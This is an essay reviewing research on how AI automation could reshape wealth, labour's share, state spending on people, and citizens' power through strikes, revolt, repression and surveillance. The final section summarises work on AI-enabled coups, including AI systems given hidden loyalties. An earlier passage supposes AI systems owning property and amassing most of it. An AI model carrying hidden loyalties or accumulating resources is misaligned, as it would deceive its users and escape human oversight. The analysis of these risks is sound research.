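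In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no shares, and about a quarter have no net wealth. The poorer half hold about half of their wealth in property, usually a home or part of one. Trammell and Patel argue that this is almost the worst asset to hold when automation takes off. A modest house near Kansas City won't help anyone build chips or robots, and the very rich won't want to live in it. The land beneath it might eventually gain value, but most of a home's value comes from the building itself or from being near other people. Land alone can be cheap enough that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, at about $920 an acre.

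Ownership of AI start-ups is narrower still. Trammell and Patel observe that an American can't easily put pension savings into xAI, but the sultan of Oman can invest in it. They also report that private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing value of assets that outsiders find hard to assess, such as proprietary technology. Large funds can pay experts to investigate before they invest, but small savers can't, so private companies have less to gain by selling shares to the public.

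### How fortunes pull apart

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. When machines need people to run them, accumulating capital is partly self-defeating. Someone with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as owners acquire more hammers, each hammer earns less and the people who can swing one earn more. If robots can swing the hammers, acquiring more of them no longer lowers returns or raises wages in this way.

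This argument assumes full automation. As long as machines need human builders and drivers, a rapid build-up of capital can raise those workers' wages, as it did in the more hopeful cases of the 100-worker economy.

Income would first become distributed more like wealth. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, income inequality would rise towards 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 100%. Since the assets most useful for AI are held more unequally than houses, it could rise above 0.75. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

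Differences in saving and returns would then widen the gap. Take two families who start with equal fortunes, one growing at 9% a year and the other at 5%. After 50 years the ratio between them is

$$\left(\frac{1.09}{1.05}\right)^{50} \approx 6.5$$

and after 100 years it is about 42. Neither family needs to be cleverer than the other. Both could earn 9%, with the second spending an extra 4% of its wealth each year. Or the first could have access to private companies that the second can't invest in. A family that starts with nothing and has no wages to save isn't in the race at all.

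Spendthrift heirs have often broken up great fortunes, but in the example, an heir who squanders half of the larger fortune sets its lead back by less than 19 years. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to make such losses rarer by using trusts that let descendants live on the income but not spend the capital quickly. Poorer families would find it harder to recover from their mistakes, because the children of someone who gambled away the family savings can get jobs and rebuild today, but couldn't earn back a similar share of the economy if wages were a tiny part of it. What children own as adults would depend on how much wealth their parents had per child and how much of it they passed on.

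Of these mechanisms, the exclusion of small investors looks the weakest. Trammell himself later told Patel that private companies still account for well under 20% of the value of American firms above a very small size, and that he expects investing in the whole market to keep getting easier for ordinary people. He also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public before long, and Anthropic has since begun to prepare for a listing. A listing would let small investors share in the company's future growth, but not in the growth that had already made it so valuable. Unequal starting wealth and unequal saving would still matter even if anyone could buy any share.

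Trammell also argues that fierce competition between AI companies would spread the gains but could leave each company afraid to slow down for safety. A company could instead keep a comfortable lead while millions of people owned its shares, which would also spread the gains. An industry can be concentrated without its ownership being concentrated, although people often treat the two as the same.

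### How much would be left for wages?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that capital's share of income can rise a long way without reaching 100%. For labour's share to vanish, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people in everything, or capital must grow faster than labour forever. He thinks the second condition is much harder to meet than it sounds, because investors will add machines only if the return covers the machines' loss of value and rewards them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year, largely because next year's chips are better, and savers want 3% on top, new machines must earn 33% a year however many already exist. If the return falls below that, the build-up stops, perhaps with capital taking 70% or 80% of income. Albrecht also objects to taxing capital as a remedy, because investors would build fewer machines and wages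 would fall.

He is right that saying capital's share of income will rise is different from saying it will rise to 100%, and that writers on AI often conflate the two. But inequality is a worry even if the share stays well below 100%. If capital took 70% of national income and households owned it in the same proportions as they now own public shares, the top 1% would receive 38% of national income from capital alone. The bottom half would receive 0.7%, plus whatever they earned from work.

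The 33% hurdle isn't decisive either. Trammell and Patel accept that AI hardware wears out or becomes obsolete quickly, and cite an estimate of 30% a year for graphics chips. But they think returns in a fully automated economy could be far higher than today's. A robot factory that could build a copy of itself within a year, for example, would easily clear the hurdle. Neither side can tell from existing data whether it could keep doing so as energy and materials ran short.

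The other route to a high labour share is for people to want things only people can provide. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell shows that this preference could be quite weak and still have a huge effect. He imagines consumers whose satisfaction is

$$u = 10(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L})$$

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods and *L* the amount of human work they consume. Machines can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one. But the first term levels off as *K* grows, so consumers eventually care very little about yet more machine-made goods, and their price collapses. If *L* stays at 1, the formula gives labour about 12% of spending when *K* is 2, 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10.

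After making the best case for labour, Trammell argues that it is probably wrong. People may never tire of some things machines can provide, such as extra years of life, and they could keep inventing new things for machines to provide. He told Patel that a Mongolian of the distant past might have predicted that people would soon have enough yogurt, yurts and transport and would spend all their extra money on singers, but people invented other things to buy.

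Time is another constraint, because human company takes up hours that become more valuable as machine-made entertainment improves. People could then decide that even a free concert isn't worth the time. Trammell also notes that arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of American GDP today, and wages in that sector less than 0.6%.

In January 2026, Trammell and Patel added to their essay that people might still work under full automation and might even earn very high wages, so none of this is a forecast of poverty.

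### Does the inequality itself matter?

In *Dos Capital*, thezvi thinks the best reason to worry about extreme wealth is that it turns into political power. He says he would happily accept other people owning galaxies if he had a thousand times his present wealth and no ageing or death. A very small tax would keep everyone in comfort, provided someone could enforce it.

That reply works better for wellbeing than for agency, because people's influence over an election or a planning decision depends largely on how much others can spend. Trammell and Patel seem to have this in mind when they say the main reason to keep private property in an automated economy would be to spread real power. If only income mattered, they add, the state might as well own all the capital and share out the proceeds.

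thezvi has a more basic complaint. He accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he doesn't believe the premises. Human beings would have to go on owning the capital, and courts would have to respect property claims of any size. If AI systems could own property too, the ones told to seek the highest returns would probably end up with most of it. Today's shareholders would then be no better protected than today's workers. The objection is a serious one, but it does little to reassure anyone who is worried about concentrated wealth, because it replaces a world with a few human owners with one that might have none.

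### Who buys the output?

Many people hope that businesses will make sure the public has money to spend, since companies would seem to have nobody to sell to if most people had little income. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) tests this idea with a model in which the owners of industry control policy.

Consumers in the model buy one unit of each good in a fixed order, from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Anyone can make a good by an old method, but one owner per good can mass-produce it more cheaply, using a fixed number of skilled staff however much the owner sells. Suppose an unskilled worker earns $100, and each unit of a good costs $10 to make by the old method and $4 by the new one, plus the fixed cost of the skilled staff. The owner charges $10, because producers using the old method could undercut any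 higher price.

Unskilled workers can buy the first ten goods. Skilled workers earn more and also buy goods further down the list, so the makers of those goods have customers. If AI replaces the skilled workers, every owner saves the cost of their salaries, but everyone now earns $100 and buys only the first ten goods. The owner of the twelfth good therefore loses all its customers, even though its costs have fallen.

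A tax on profits can bring the customers back. If the government takes half of all profits and pays them out as a universal basic income (UBI), each person gets about $43 and can buy 14 goods. The owner of the twelfth good makes $3 per customer instead of nothing. But the owners of the first ten goods make $3 instead of $6, and total profits after tax fall from $60 to about $43 per customer.

The outcome depends on which owners get their way. If the owner of the twelfth good could decide alone, she would choose a tax of about 28%, just high enough for people to afford her product. If the state couldn't collect that much, she would rather block AI and keep the skilled workers as customers. But if owners compete by paying politicians, the makers of necessities win because they have the most to spend. They don't need a prosperous middle class, so they get AI with no basic income. If they expected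 public pressure to force a generous basic income, they might pay to block AI instead.

Saint-Paul also proves that, when skill levels vary continuously, owners as a group make more profit with AI and no redistribution than if AI is blocked, even though far fewer goods may be mass-produced. So each company's need for customers doesn't give companies as a whole a reason to keep the public well off. The result changes in one extension of the model: if owners care enough about staying in business for its own sake, those who would lose their markets may pay enough to keep AI out.

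The prediction that the mass market shrinks depends heavily on prices staying at $10. Saint-Paul assumes that no newcomer can use AI to compete with an existing owner. If one could, the price might fall to $4, and a worker with $100 could buy 25 goods instead of ten. Cheap and widely available AI would then protect consumers much better than the self-interest of the companies selling to them. It would help less with anything that stayed scarce, such as housing in a popular city.

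The model also leaves out investment and treats the owners as too few for their consumption to matter. In a real economy, they could spend a great deal, both on goods for themselves and on investments such as data centres. Imas told Patel that AI could shrink the whole economy through lack of demand only if the rich wanted nothing more and also stopped investing. He finds this improbable, though he accepts that rapid automation could put many people out of work.

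Forethought lists other goods, including weapons, lawyers and advertising, that buyers may never have enough of because their value depends on having more than a rival. Companies could therefore find plenty of buyers for their output while making fewer of the things most people need.

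## Why states and firms might stop investing in people

A government that pays for schools, clinics and courts gets some of the money back, because educated, healthy and secure people earn more and pay more tax. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI will remove this reason for looking after people, and they call the result the intelligence curse. Their argument has five steps:

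1. States and firms spend money on people partly because productive people bring in taxes and profits.
2. As AI takes over work, it will supply most of those taxes and profits instead.
3. Spending on people's skills and health will then bring in little extra revenue.
4. No other motive will be strong enough to keep the spending up.
5. States and firms will therefore spend less on people.

Finance ministers think about future tax receipts, and we will be able to observe whether AI comes to supply most of a state's revenue. *The Intelligence Curse* suggests comparing national budgets with those of resource-rich states. In 2022 the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, got 11.5% of its revenue from corporate taxes, while Norway gets about 30% from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%.

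Falling wages, rather than AI income itself, would make people a bad investment for the state. Suppose a place at a technical college costs the state $50,000 and raises the graduate's lifetime taxes by $80,000. The state still gains $30,000 from the place if AI companies start paying it enormous sums. The gain disappears only if AI can do what the college teaches and the graduate's extra pay shrinks. Wages might not fall while people still do the physical work. In the 100-worker economy with ten times as much cognitive input, an electrician earned more than twice as much as before. A government there might close law schools, but it would still have good reason to train electricians.

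The argument depends most on its fourth step, the claim that no other motive would keep the spending up. Drago and Laine recognise one other motive, that people can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or rebelling, but they expect AI to weaken it too. They give goodwill no weight. *The Intelligence Curse* accepts that culture and institutions can resist economic incentives for a long time, but predicts that the incentives will eventually win.

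This step is easier to accept for companies than for states. Drago and Laine imagine an AI system that does a junior employee's work 20% faster and 10% better for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. They expect most firms to stop hiring beginners first and dismiss existing staff later, from the bottom of the company upwards. Firms invest in beginners by giving them simple tasks and training so that they can one day manage others. The payroll data on young Americans fit the early part of this prediction, although AI probably explains only part of the gap. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and sceptical managers could slow the process. Unlike firms, governments may have to face the graduates they no longer need at an election. Drago and Laine use the history of oil to argue that governments would neglect people too.

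### The theory of the rentier state

A rentier state lives mainly on income from resources and so has little need to tax its people. Hussein Mahdavy gave the term its modern meaning in a 1970 study of Iran, applying it to states that receive substantial rents from foreigners. Hazem Beblawi later added the conditions that the money goes directly to the state and that only a few people help generate it, while the majority just distribute or spend it. The last condition comes closest to describing an economy run by AI.

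Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, divided the theory that it does into claims he could test. Rulers with oil money may face fewer demands for representation because they don't need to tax people. Historians of early modern England and France have argued that such demands arose when kings tried to raise taxes. Rulers can also use oil money to buy off people who might otherwise press for change, to stop independent businesses and associations from forming, or to pay for soldiers and police. Finally, growth that comes from oil may not create the educated, specialised workforce that elsewhere had the skills to organise and bargain.

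Specialists disagree about whether taxation leads to demands for democracy. Ross quotes the Middle East scholar John Waterbury, who found little evidence that it ever had in that region. Heavy taxes had caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but the rebels had not called for democracy.

This theory is also in tension with the intelligence curse. A ruler who buys political quiet has to spend money on the public, so the theory can predict generous welfare alongside weak political rights. Other political scientists expect oil rulers to neglect their people and keep the money. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who set out both views. They think rulers neglect their people by default, because welfare brings them little economic return and an educated public may cause trouble, but that rulers who feel threatened will pay for welfare. Evidence that oil harms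 democracy therefore doesn't show that oil states neglect their people.

### How much oil harms democracy

Ross studied 113 states from 1971 to 1997, using a democracy scale from 0 to 10. He controlled for income, religion, OECD membership and each country's earlier level of democracy. A rise of one standard deviation in oil exports as a share of GDP was associated with a fall of 0.49 points in the democracy score over five years. For a state as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995, the predicted fall was 1.5 points.

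The predicted loss of democracy was much smaller in richer countries. Ross considered a country of 20 million people that discovers enough oil to export $10 billion worth a year. It would lose 0.93 points in five years if its initial income were $800 a head, but only 0.16 if it were $8,000. He also found that food exports did not reduce democracy. He notes that farming employs more people for a given value of exports and brings the state less revenue, so the finding fits the idea that what matters is whether a government needs its people.

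He reports in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. This is a serious weakness in his result, because countries with oil may have been less democratic for historical reasons unrelated to oil.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo pursued this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data that go back as far as 1800, and found no resource curse. When they examined 53 resource-dependent countries one by one, only eight showed the expected decline in democracy. In 19 countries resources and democracy rose together, and in the other 26 they found no clear pattern.

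Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion about recent decades. Until 1918 no country produced $100 worth of oil per person, and only four did in 1949, so most of the two centuries of data could show little about oil's effect on democracy. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democratic more than twice as often as countries with it. Many of Haber and Menaldo's oil states had become more democratic, but they had fallen behind the rest of the world.

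Andersen and Ross think the change came about because governments began to receive most of the oil money. Foreign companies had taken most of the rent until governments nationalised their assets or renegotiated their contracts. By one estimate they cite, expropriation raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. The theory of the rentier state is about governments with oil money, and most governments of oil-producing countries had little of it before then.

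The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. On a 100-point scale, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered the democracy score over five years by one point if the researchers dated the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they dated it to 1984. Among oil-producing countries after 1984, oil explained only about 3% of the variation in democracy. The researchers argue that these figures are too low because they average over democracies, which oil does not seem to harm, and autocracies, which it helps to survive.

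Two meta-analyses reach different conclusions, mainly because they ask different questions. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, found a negative link between oil and democracy that was large enough to matter but varied by region and by a country's institutions. He also found signs that oil harms democracy indirectly by holding back education, which is closer to Drago and Laine's claim than most of this literature. Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2015), in *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, examined 402 estimates from 33 studies and found only weak support for the idea that resources slow growth. Roughly 40% of papers reported a negative effect, 40% no effect and 20% a positive one. *The Intelligence Curse* relies on both ideas, but the economic one has much weaker support.

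By 2015 the evidence that oil helps autocracies to survive was fairly strong. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reports that since 1960 no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico has successfully become democratic. Results for countries that were already democracies were mixed. Latin American dictatorships are an exception, since those with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it, according to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*.

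### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Oil states differ widely in how they treat their people, and averages don't show this. Eibl and Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two countries with similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single ruler for decades. Adding Norway to the comparison shows what oil can do in a country that was already a democracy.

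| | Norway | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource income | About 30% of state revenue | Just over $8,000 per person a year | About the same as Oman |
| Public services | Large welfare state, plus a public fund worth over $300,000 per person | Grew rapidly under Sultan Qaboos | Very few outside the security forces |
| Deaths of young children per 1,000 births | About 3 in 2010 | 159 in 1971, 9 in 2010 | 263 in 1971, 109 in 2010 |
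| Political rights | Stable democracy since 1905 | Monarchy in which the sultan has the final say | Same president since 1979 |

Oman is the hardest of these cases for Drago and Laine. Its ruler, Qaboos, did not depend on taxing his people and they could not vote him out, yet very few of their children now die. Eibl and Hertog argue that he spent on his people because he feared revolt, and he did come to power during an armed rebellion. If they are right, his motive was selfish, but he still spent the money on people. Omanis gained a great deal of wellbeing but very little political agency, much like the woman with the stipend. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can withdraw this kind of generosity, and that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove his fear of revolt.

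Norway had honest officials, working courts and a free press before it found oil, and voters could punish a government that wasted the money. Such institutions seem to matter in other countries too. Masi and Ricciuti found that most of the countries they studied became less democratic in the long run after large oil discoveries, but those that were already highly democratic did not. Drago and Laine treat Norway as proof that good government can break the resource curse, though they think few countries could copy it.

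Norway's experience with oil is encouraging for the United States and other rich democracies that expect large AI revenues. But a democracy can deteriorate before the money arrives, and oil never took away most Norwegians' jobs. They kept paying taxes, and about 70% of the state's revenue still came from sources other than oil.

### How far AI resembles oil

AI looks less dangerous than oil in some ways. An oil company needs geologists and drilling crews but hardly needs its country's citizens as customers, while AI companies sell to households and to firms that serve them. AI companies will also need skilled engineers for some time, and those engineers can demand good schools and hospitals for their families. Neither protection is permanent. In Saint-Paul's model, companies as a group can profit from automation even when many of their customers become poorer, and AI companies are trying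 to automate their own research.

AI income is also easier to move than oil income, because a company can copy a model to a data centre abroad or book its profits in a country with lower taxes. Chip factories and power stations are much harder to relocate, so governments that control these would have more bargaining power. A government without them might never collect anything like the 98% of profits that oil states took in 1974. It would then be less of a rentier, and would still want whatever tax its people could pay. But it would also have less money for schools and clinics, just as falling wages were shrinking its income tax receipts, so people could lose these services without their rulers becoming any richer.

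In other respects AI could be worse than oil. Oil states still need workers, clerks and soldiers, and a ruler who neglects them all risks his own safety. *The Intelligence Curse* uses ancient warfare to show how technology can change whom a ruler needs. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with chariots and bronze weapons could dominate a battlefield. Iron made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. Robots and autonomous weapons could reverse that change, although AI that did only cognitive work would not. Oil also runs out or loses its market, which gives countries such as Saudi Arabia a reason to develop other industries that employ people. Drago and Laine see no such limit on AI.

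The Gulf states have already largely separated work from citizenship. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work in private companies. Citizens receive free education, secure government jobs and other benefits, while many of the migrants who build the cities live in crowded dormitories and have almost no political rights. If rulers looked after people in proportion to the revenue they produced, the migrants would do much better. Belonging to the nation clearly matters, and so does the fact that rulers can deport discontented migrants but usually not discontented citizens.

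Drago and Laine have another argument, which applies even to a government that wants to be generous. If one state taxes its AI companies to support people while a rival reinvests everything, the rival may pull ahead. How quickly depends on the amounts. Suppose both economies would grow at 10% a year if they reinvested all their output, and that giving a tenth of it to the public cuts growth to 9%. After 50 years the less generous economy would be about 1.6 times as large:

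$$\left(\frac{1.10}{1.09}\right)^{50} \approx 1.6$$

A gap of that size could matter to a country that fears invasion, but it would take half a century to develop. If the economy grew to ten times its current size, a tenth of its output would equal today's entire output. Most governments could afford to support their people generously for a long time, unless they faced a rival of similar military strength.

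### What pensions and disability benefits prove

Trammell and Ho (2026) give the strongest reply to these arguments in *Controlling the capital after AGI*. Almost every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour earns little, including destitute and disabled people and, above all, the elderly. OECD countries spend roughly 8% of GDP on public pensions and about 5% on education. If governments mainly wanted a return on their money, they would spend more on education than on pensions.

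Trammell and Ho also explain how such payments could survive when nobody needs the recipients' work. If one rich person cheats on his taxes today, the others' taxes pay for the courts that punish him. Each keeps paying because anyone who stopped would be punished too. Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would stop this from lasting forever, although they understand why people might want a firmer guarantee than an arrangement among the wealthy.

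The elderly are an unusual group, however. They vote in large numbers, and most of them worked and paid contributions for decades, so others see their pensions as earned. Their children would otherwise have to support them. Nearly every worker also expects to be old one day, so a 30-year-old who votes for generous pensions is partly voting for her own.

People who have never been able to work are a better test. In the United States, a disabled person without a work record can receive Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit worth at most about $1,000 a month. The average retired worker gets about twice as much from Social Security. This suggests past work matters a lot, but the smaller payment still goes to people who have paid in little or nothing and can't strike because they have no job. Drago and Laine's account can't easily explain this payment by economic return, and the recipients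 are too few to vote a government out. But they have relatives and sympathisers who vote, and anybody could become disabled.

The comparison with pensioners may make the public's position under full automation look weaker than it would be in a working democracy. Pensioners are a minority who depend on the sympathy of workers. Once almost everybody lived on transfers, recipients would be nearly the whole electorate, and a government that had to win elections could hardly cut them off.

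Millions of workers now fund pensions through their taxes. They have no practical way to agree to stop paying, and most hope to draw a pension themselves. If a few dozen owners supplied most of the revenue, they could agree to stop much more easily, and none of them would ever need a pension.

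## How citizens could lose the power to compel concessions

If a few dozen owners stopped paying for everyone else, people could try four ways to make them resume. Workers could strike, crowds could revolt, soldiers and officials could refuse to carry out the government's orders, and voters could elect a government that taxed the owners more. People often combine these methods. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor while the elected ministers fled. Trade unions called a general strike that stopped the city's trams and power stations, senior civil servants ignored Kapp's instructions, and he gave up within a week.

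AI wouldn't weaken all four at the same time, because it can replace a striking clerk long before it can replace an infantry battalion.

### Strikes

Employers give in to a strike when holding out would cost them more than meeting the strikers' demands. The cost of holding out depends on how much of the work only the strikers can do. In the 100-worker economy, a strike by half the workers halves output before AI arrives. Once AI does all the cognitive work and all 100 people do physical work, a strike by half of them cuts output by only 24%. The loss is 42% if firms find it hard to substitute one kind of work for the other and AI supplies ten times as much cognitive work as people used to. A strike by everyone would still stop production, but under full automation it would have no effect on output.

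Hollywood's screenwriters could still compel concessions in 2023, when they stopped work for nearly five months. Dorrell reports that the contract they won barred studios from treating AI-generated content as "source material". The studios had to settle because they had no machine that could write a good series. But union contracts last only a few years, so workers must be able to strike again to keep such a clause, and a long strike gives employers another reason to look for machines that can replace them.

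The people who build AI currently have more power to compel concessions than almost anyone. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he was reinstated, and he was back within five days. Staff could use the same threat to stop a company from doing something they thought dangerous, but the threat weakens as AI takes over more of the research.

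People who live on transfers can't strike, because they have no jobs. They could boycott a company's products, but if Saint-Paul is right that owners as a group can profit while the mass market shrinks, a boycott by people with little money wouldn't worry them much. This is a reason to secure bargaining rights early. *AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024) recommends stronger unions and a say for workers in how employers use new technology, especially in the white-collar jobs that AI is likely to disrupt.

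### The price of preventing a revolt

People without jobs can still revolt, and the threat may be enough to win them something. Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lecture slides, sets out a simple model of this that he developed with the political scientist James Robinson. A rich elite receives a share θ of national income. If the other citizens revolt they always win, and the elite is left with nothing, but the fighting permanently destroys a share μ of the economy. The citizens have 1 − θ now and would have 1 − μ afterwards, so they gain from a revolt only if

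$$\theta > \mu$$

To prevent one, the elite has to make up the difference. If the threat never fades and taxes waste nothing, the smallest transfer that will do is

$$\theta - \mu$$

The table works this out for three cases, in shares of today's national income.

| Elite's share | Share a revolt would destroy | Citizens have now | Citizens would have after a revolt | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
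| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.01 | None |

An elite that grows richer therefore has more to concede, unless AI also makes revolt hopeless. AI could do that by making revolt more destructive. For example, owners might be able to disable their models from abroad, or those who control the supply of chips might refuse to sell them to a revolutionary government, leaving it with ageing machines.

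AI could also make a revolt less likely to succeed. Suppose a revolt would destroy 40% of the economy, and citizens would get the rest if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. If the elite takes 60% of income, citizens need at least a two-in-three chance of success for a revolt to be worthwhile. If the elite takes 95%, they need only a one-in-twelve chance, because they have so little to lose. A regime that wanted to keep 95% without paying anyone off would therefore need very reliable means of repression.

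Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North‐Korea?*, objects that Acemoglu and Robinson infer what a group will do from what would benefit it as a whole. But each person would prefer to stay at home while others take the risk, which is one reason very poor and unequal countries can go decades without an uprising. Acemoglu and Robinson's model also assumes that the winners share the spoils equally, whereas revolutionary leaders have often kept them for themselves.

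The elite is sometimes a group other than the rich, such as white South Africans under apartheid or, at times, the Argentine army (Acemoglu and Robinson 2006). Citizens may find it harder to bargain with a general who fears prison or execution than with a shareholder who fears a tax.

### Why elites once shared power

Real threats do fade, and this makes buying people off much harder. Suppose citizens can organise a revolt in only one year out of ten, and the elite pays them only in those years. The transfer then has to make up for all the calm years in which they get nothing:

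$$\text{transfer in a threatening year} = \frac{\theta - \mu}{1 - \beta(1 - q)}$$

Here *q* is the chance of a threat in a given year and β is how much people value next year's income compared with this year's. With *q* at 0.1, β at 0.95 and the figures from the first row of the table, the elite would have to hand over about 1.4 times the national income, which is impossible. The elite could promise to keep paying in calm years, but citizens would have little reason to believe it.

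In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that elites solved this problem by giving people the vote. Citizens who are strong for one year can use that year to win a lasting right to vote, and then set taxes themselves. The argument implies that elites facing a constant threat have less need to extend the vote, because citizens can trust them to keep paying. They suggest this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the nineteenth century, created a welfare state.

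British history fits the theory in part. Parliament extended the vote to more people in 1832, 1867 and 1884. The first reform came two years after farm labourers rioted across southern England and smashed threshing machines. The Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, although the First World War probably caused much of that rise.

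The 1832 reform fits Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation badly. It left only about one man in five in England and Wales with a vote, and they accept that a reform has no value as a commitment if it leaves the poor in a minority. They also discuss three rival explanations: that the elite's values changed, that factions within the elite competed for new supporters, and that the middle class pushed for reform. They think all three probably played some part, especially in giving women the vote, but that fear of revolution mattered most in extending the vote to the poor in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden.

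The vote hasn't always led to redistribution either. In *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2013) found that democracy does not uniformly reduce inequality, and that inequality tends to rise after democratisation in some conditions, such as where land ownership is very unequal. So the historical evidence that unrest can win political rights is stronger than the evidence that those rights reliably make people more equal.

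### When repression is cheaper than sharing

At Davos in 2025, a hundred millionaires signed an open letter describing the choice facing people like them as "taxes or pitchforks". Elites can also pay for police and soldiers. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a government that acts only for the owners of capital and can limit automation, give workers public services, or repress them.

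This model addresses Apolte's objection, because workers have to coordinate. Each has a rough idea of how strong the regime is and joins a revolt only if enough others seem likely to join. If a worker who revolts loses only his wage, the regime's chance of survival is proportional to labour's share of income divided by capital's. A fall in the labour share from 60% to 20% would therefore cut that chance to a sixth of what it was.

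Individual firms ignore the risk of revolution when they automate, since no single firm's decision makes a revolution noticeably more likely. Owners as a group would like firms to automate less. If limiting automation were the government's only tool, it would choose the level of automation that gives workers the highest wages, even though it cares nothing for workers.

Workers fare much worse once the government has other tools. As firms automate more, the government has to spend more to keep workers content, while repression costs the same share of output however much firms automate. Unless the threat of revolt is very weak, the government therefore eventually turns to repression, sometimes after a long period of generosity. Allowing firms to create new kinds of work for people doesn't change this.

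In one of the paper's numerical examples, repression costs 65% of output and still leaves a 5% chance of a successful revolt, so owners who repress can expect to keep about 33% of output. Owners who share pay a tax of about half once machines do nearly everything, and still face a 38% chance of revolt, so they can expect to keep about 31%. Owners therefore choose repression by a small margin. If AI brought the cost of repression down to 20% of output, owners who repress could expect to keep 76%, far more than the 31% from sharing.

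The same calculation applies to a democracy. When capital is plentiful, owners in the model gain from a coup if the tax rate exceeds

$$1 - (1 - R)(1 - \chi)$$

where *R* is the share of output that repression costs and χ is the remaining chance of a successful revolt. At a cost of 65% they would put up with taxes of up to about 67%. At 20% they would put up with only 24%, and most rich democracies already collect more than that.

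These numbers are illustrative, and the model is not based on data. It assumes that the owners act as one, have no scruples, and do not worry that the generals who carry out their coup might take the money themselves. Real governments have responded to similar unrest in different ways. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Mexico repressed miners who feared that machines would replace them, whereas the US authorities responded to the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943 by finding new ways to compensate workers. Brazil met land protests in the 1990s with both. Still, the argument gives a reason to watch whether repression is becoming cheaper.

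Surveillance is the part of repression that AI can most obviously make cheaper. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 employees and 180,000 informers, together roughly one for every 60 people in a country of some 16 million. Their work was mostly listening, reading and writing reports. A state that gave this cognitive work to AI could watch everybody with a small staff, and would not have to rely on neighbours to inform on each other.

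The best evidence comes from China. In *Artificial Intelligence and Governments*, the economist Martin Beraja cites *AI-tocracy*, a paper he wrote with three colleagues. It found that local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that protests then became less likely in conditions that had previously encouraged them. Cameras that identify faces do much less than a system that reads every message and works out who is organising a strike, so these results may understate what newer AI could do. But China already had a large police force and little free press, and the same cameras might have less effect where courts and newspapers could challenge their use.

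### Soldiers and officials who refuse

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The Stasi knew who many of the organisers were, but the armed police and troops waiting for the march did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. In June of the same year, Chinese soldiers had fired on protesters in Beijing. Soldiers do not always refuse to shoot protesters, but every ruler who depends on human soldiers has to consider that they might.

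Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, calls this kind of restraint an implicit guardrail, which no constitution has to mention. Employees may refuse an unethical task or tell the press about it, most soldiers would not fire on civilians, and an institution fails if enough people leave. Fisher worries that these restraints will disappear once machines do the work, even though the written rules remain unchanged.

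In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how AI could be used to seize power. In a summary of the paper, they point out that even dictators now rely on other people, because armies need personnel and governments need civil servants. They think heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects are most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, and that one could happen in an established democracy. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning and weapons development.

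AI could concentrate power in at least three ways. AI workers could be loyal to the head of an institution rather than to the institution or the law. Someone could give AI systems hidden loyalties that their users would struggle to detect. A few people could also have capabilities that everyone else lacks, either because one project is far ahead of its rivals or because a small group inside a project controls its best systems.

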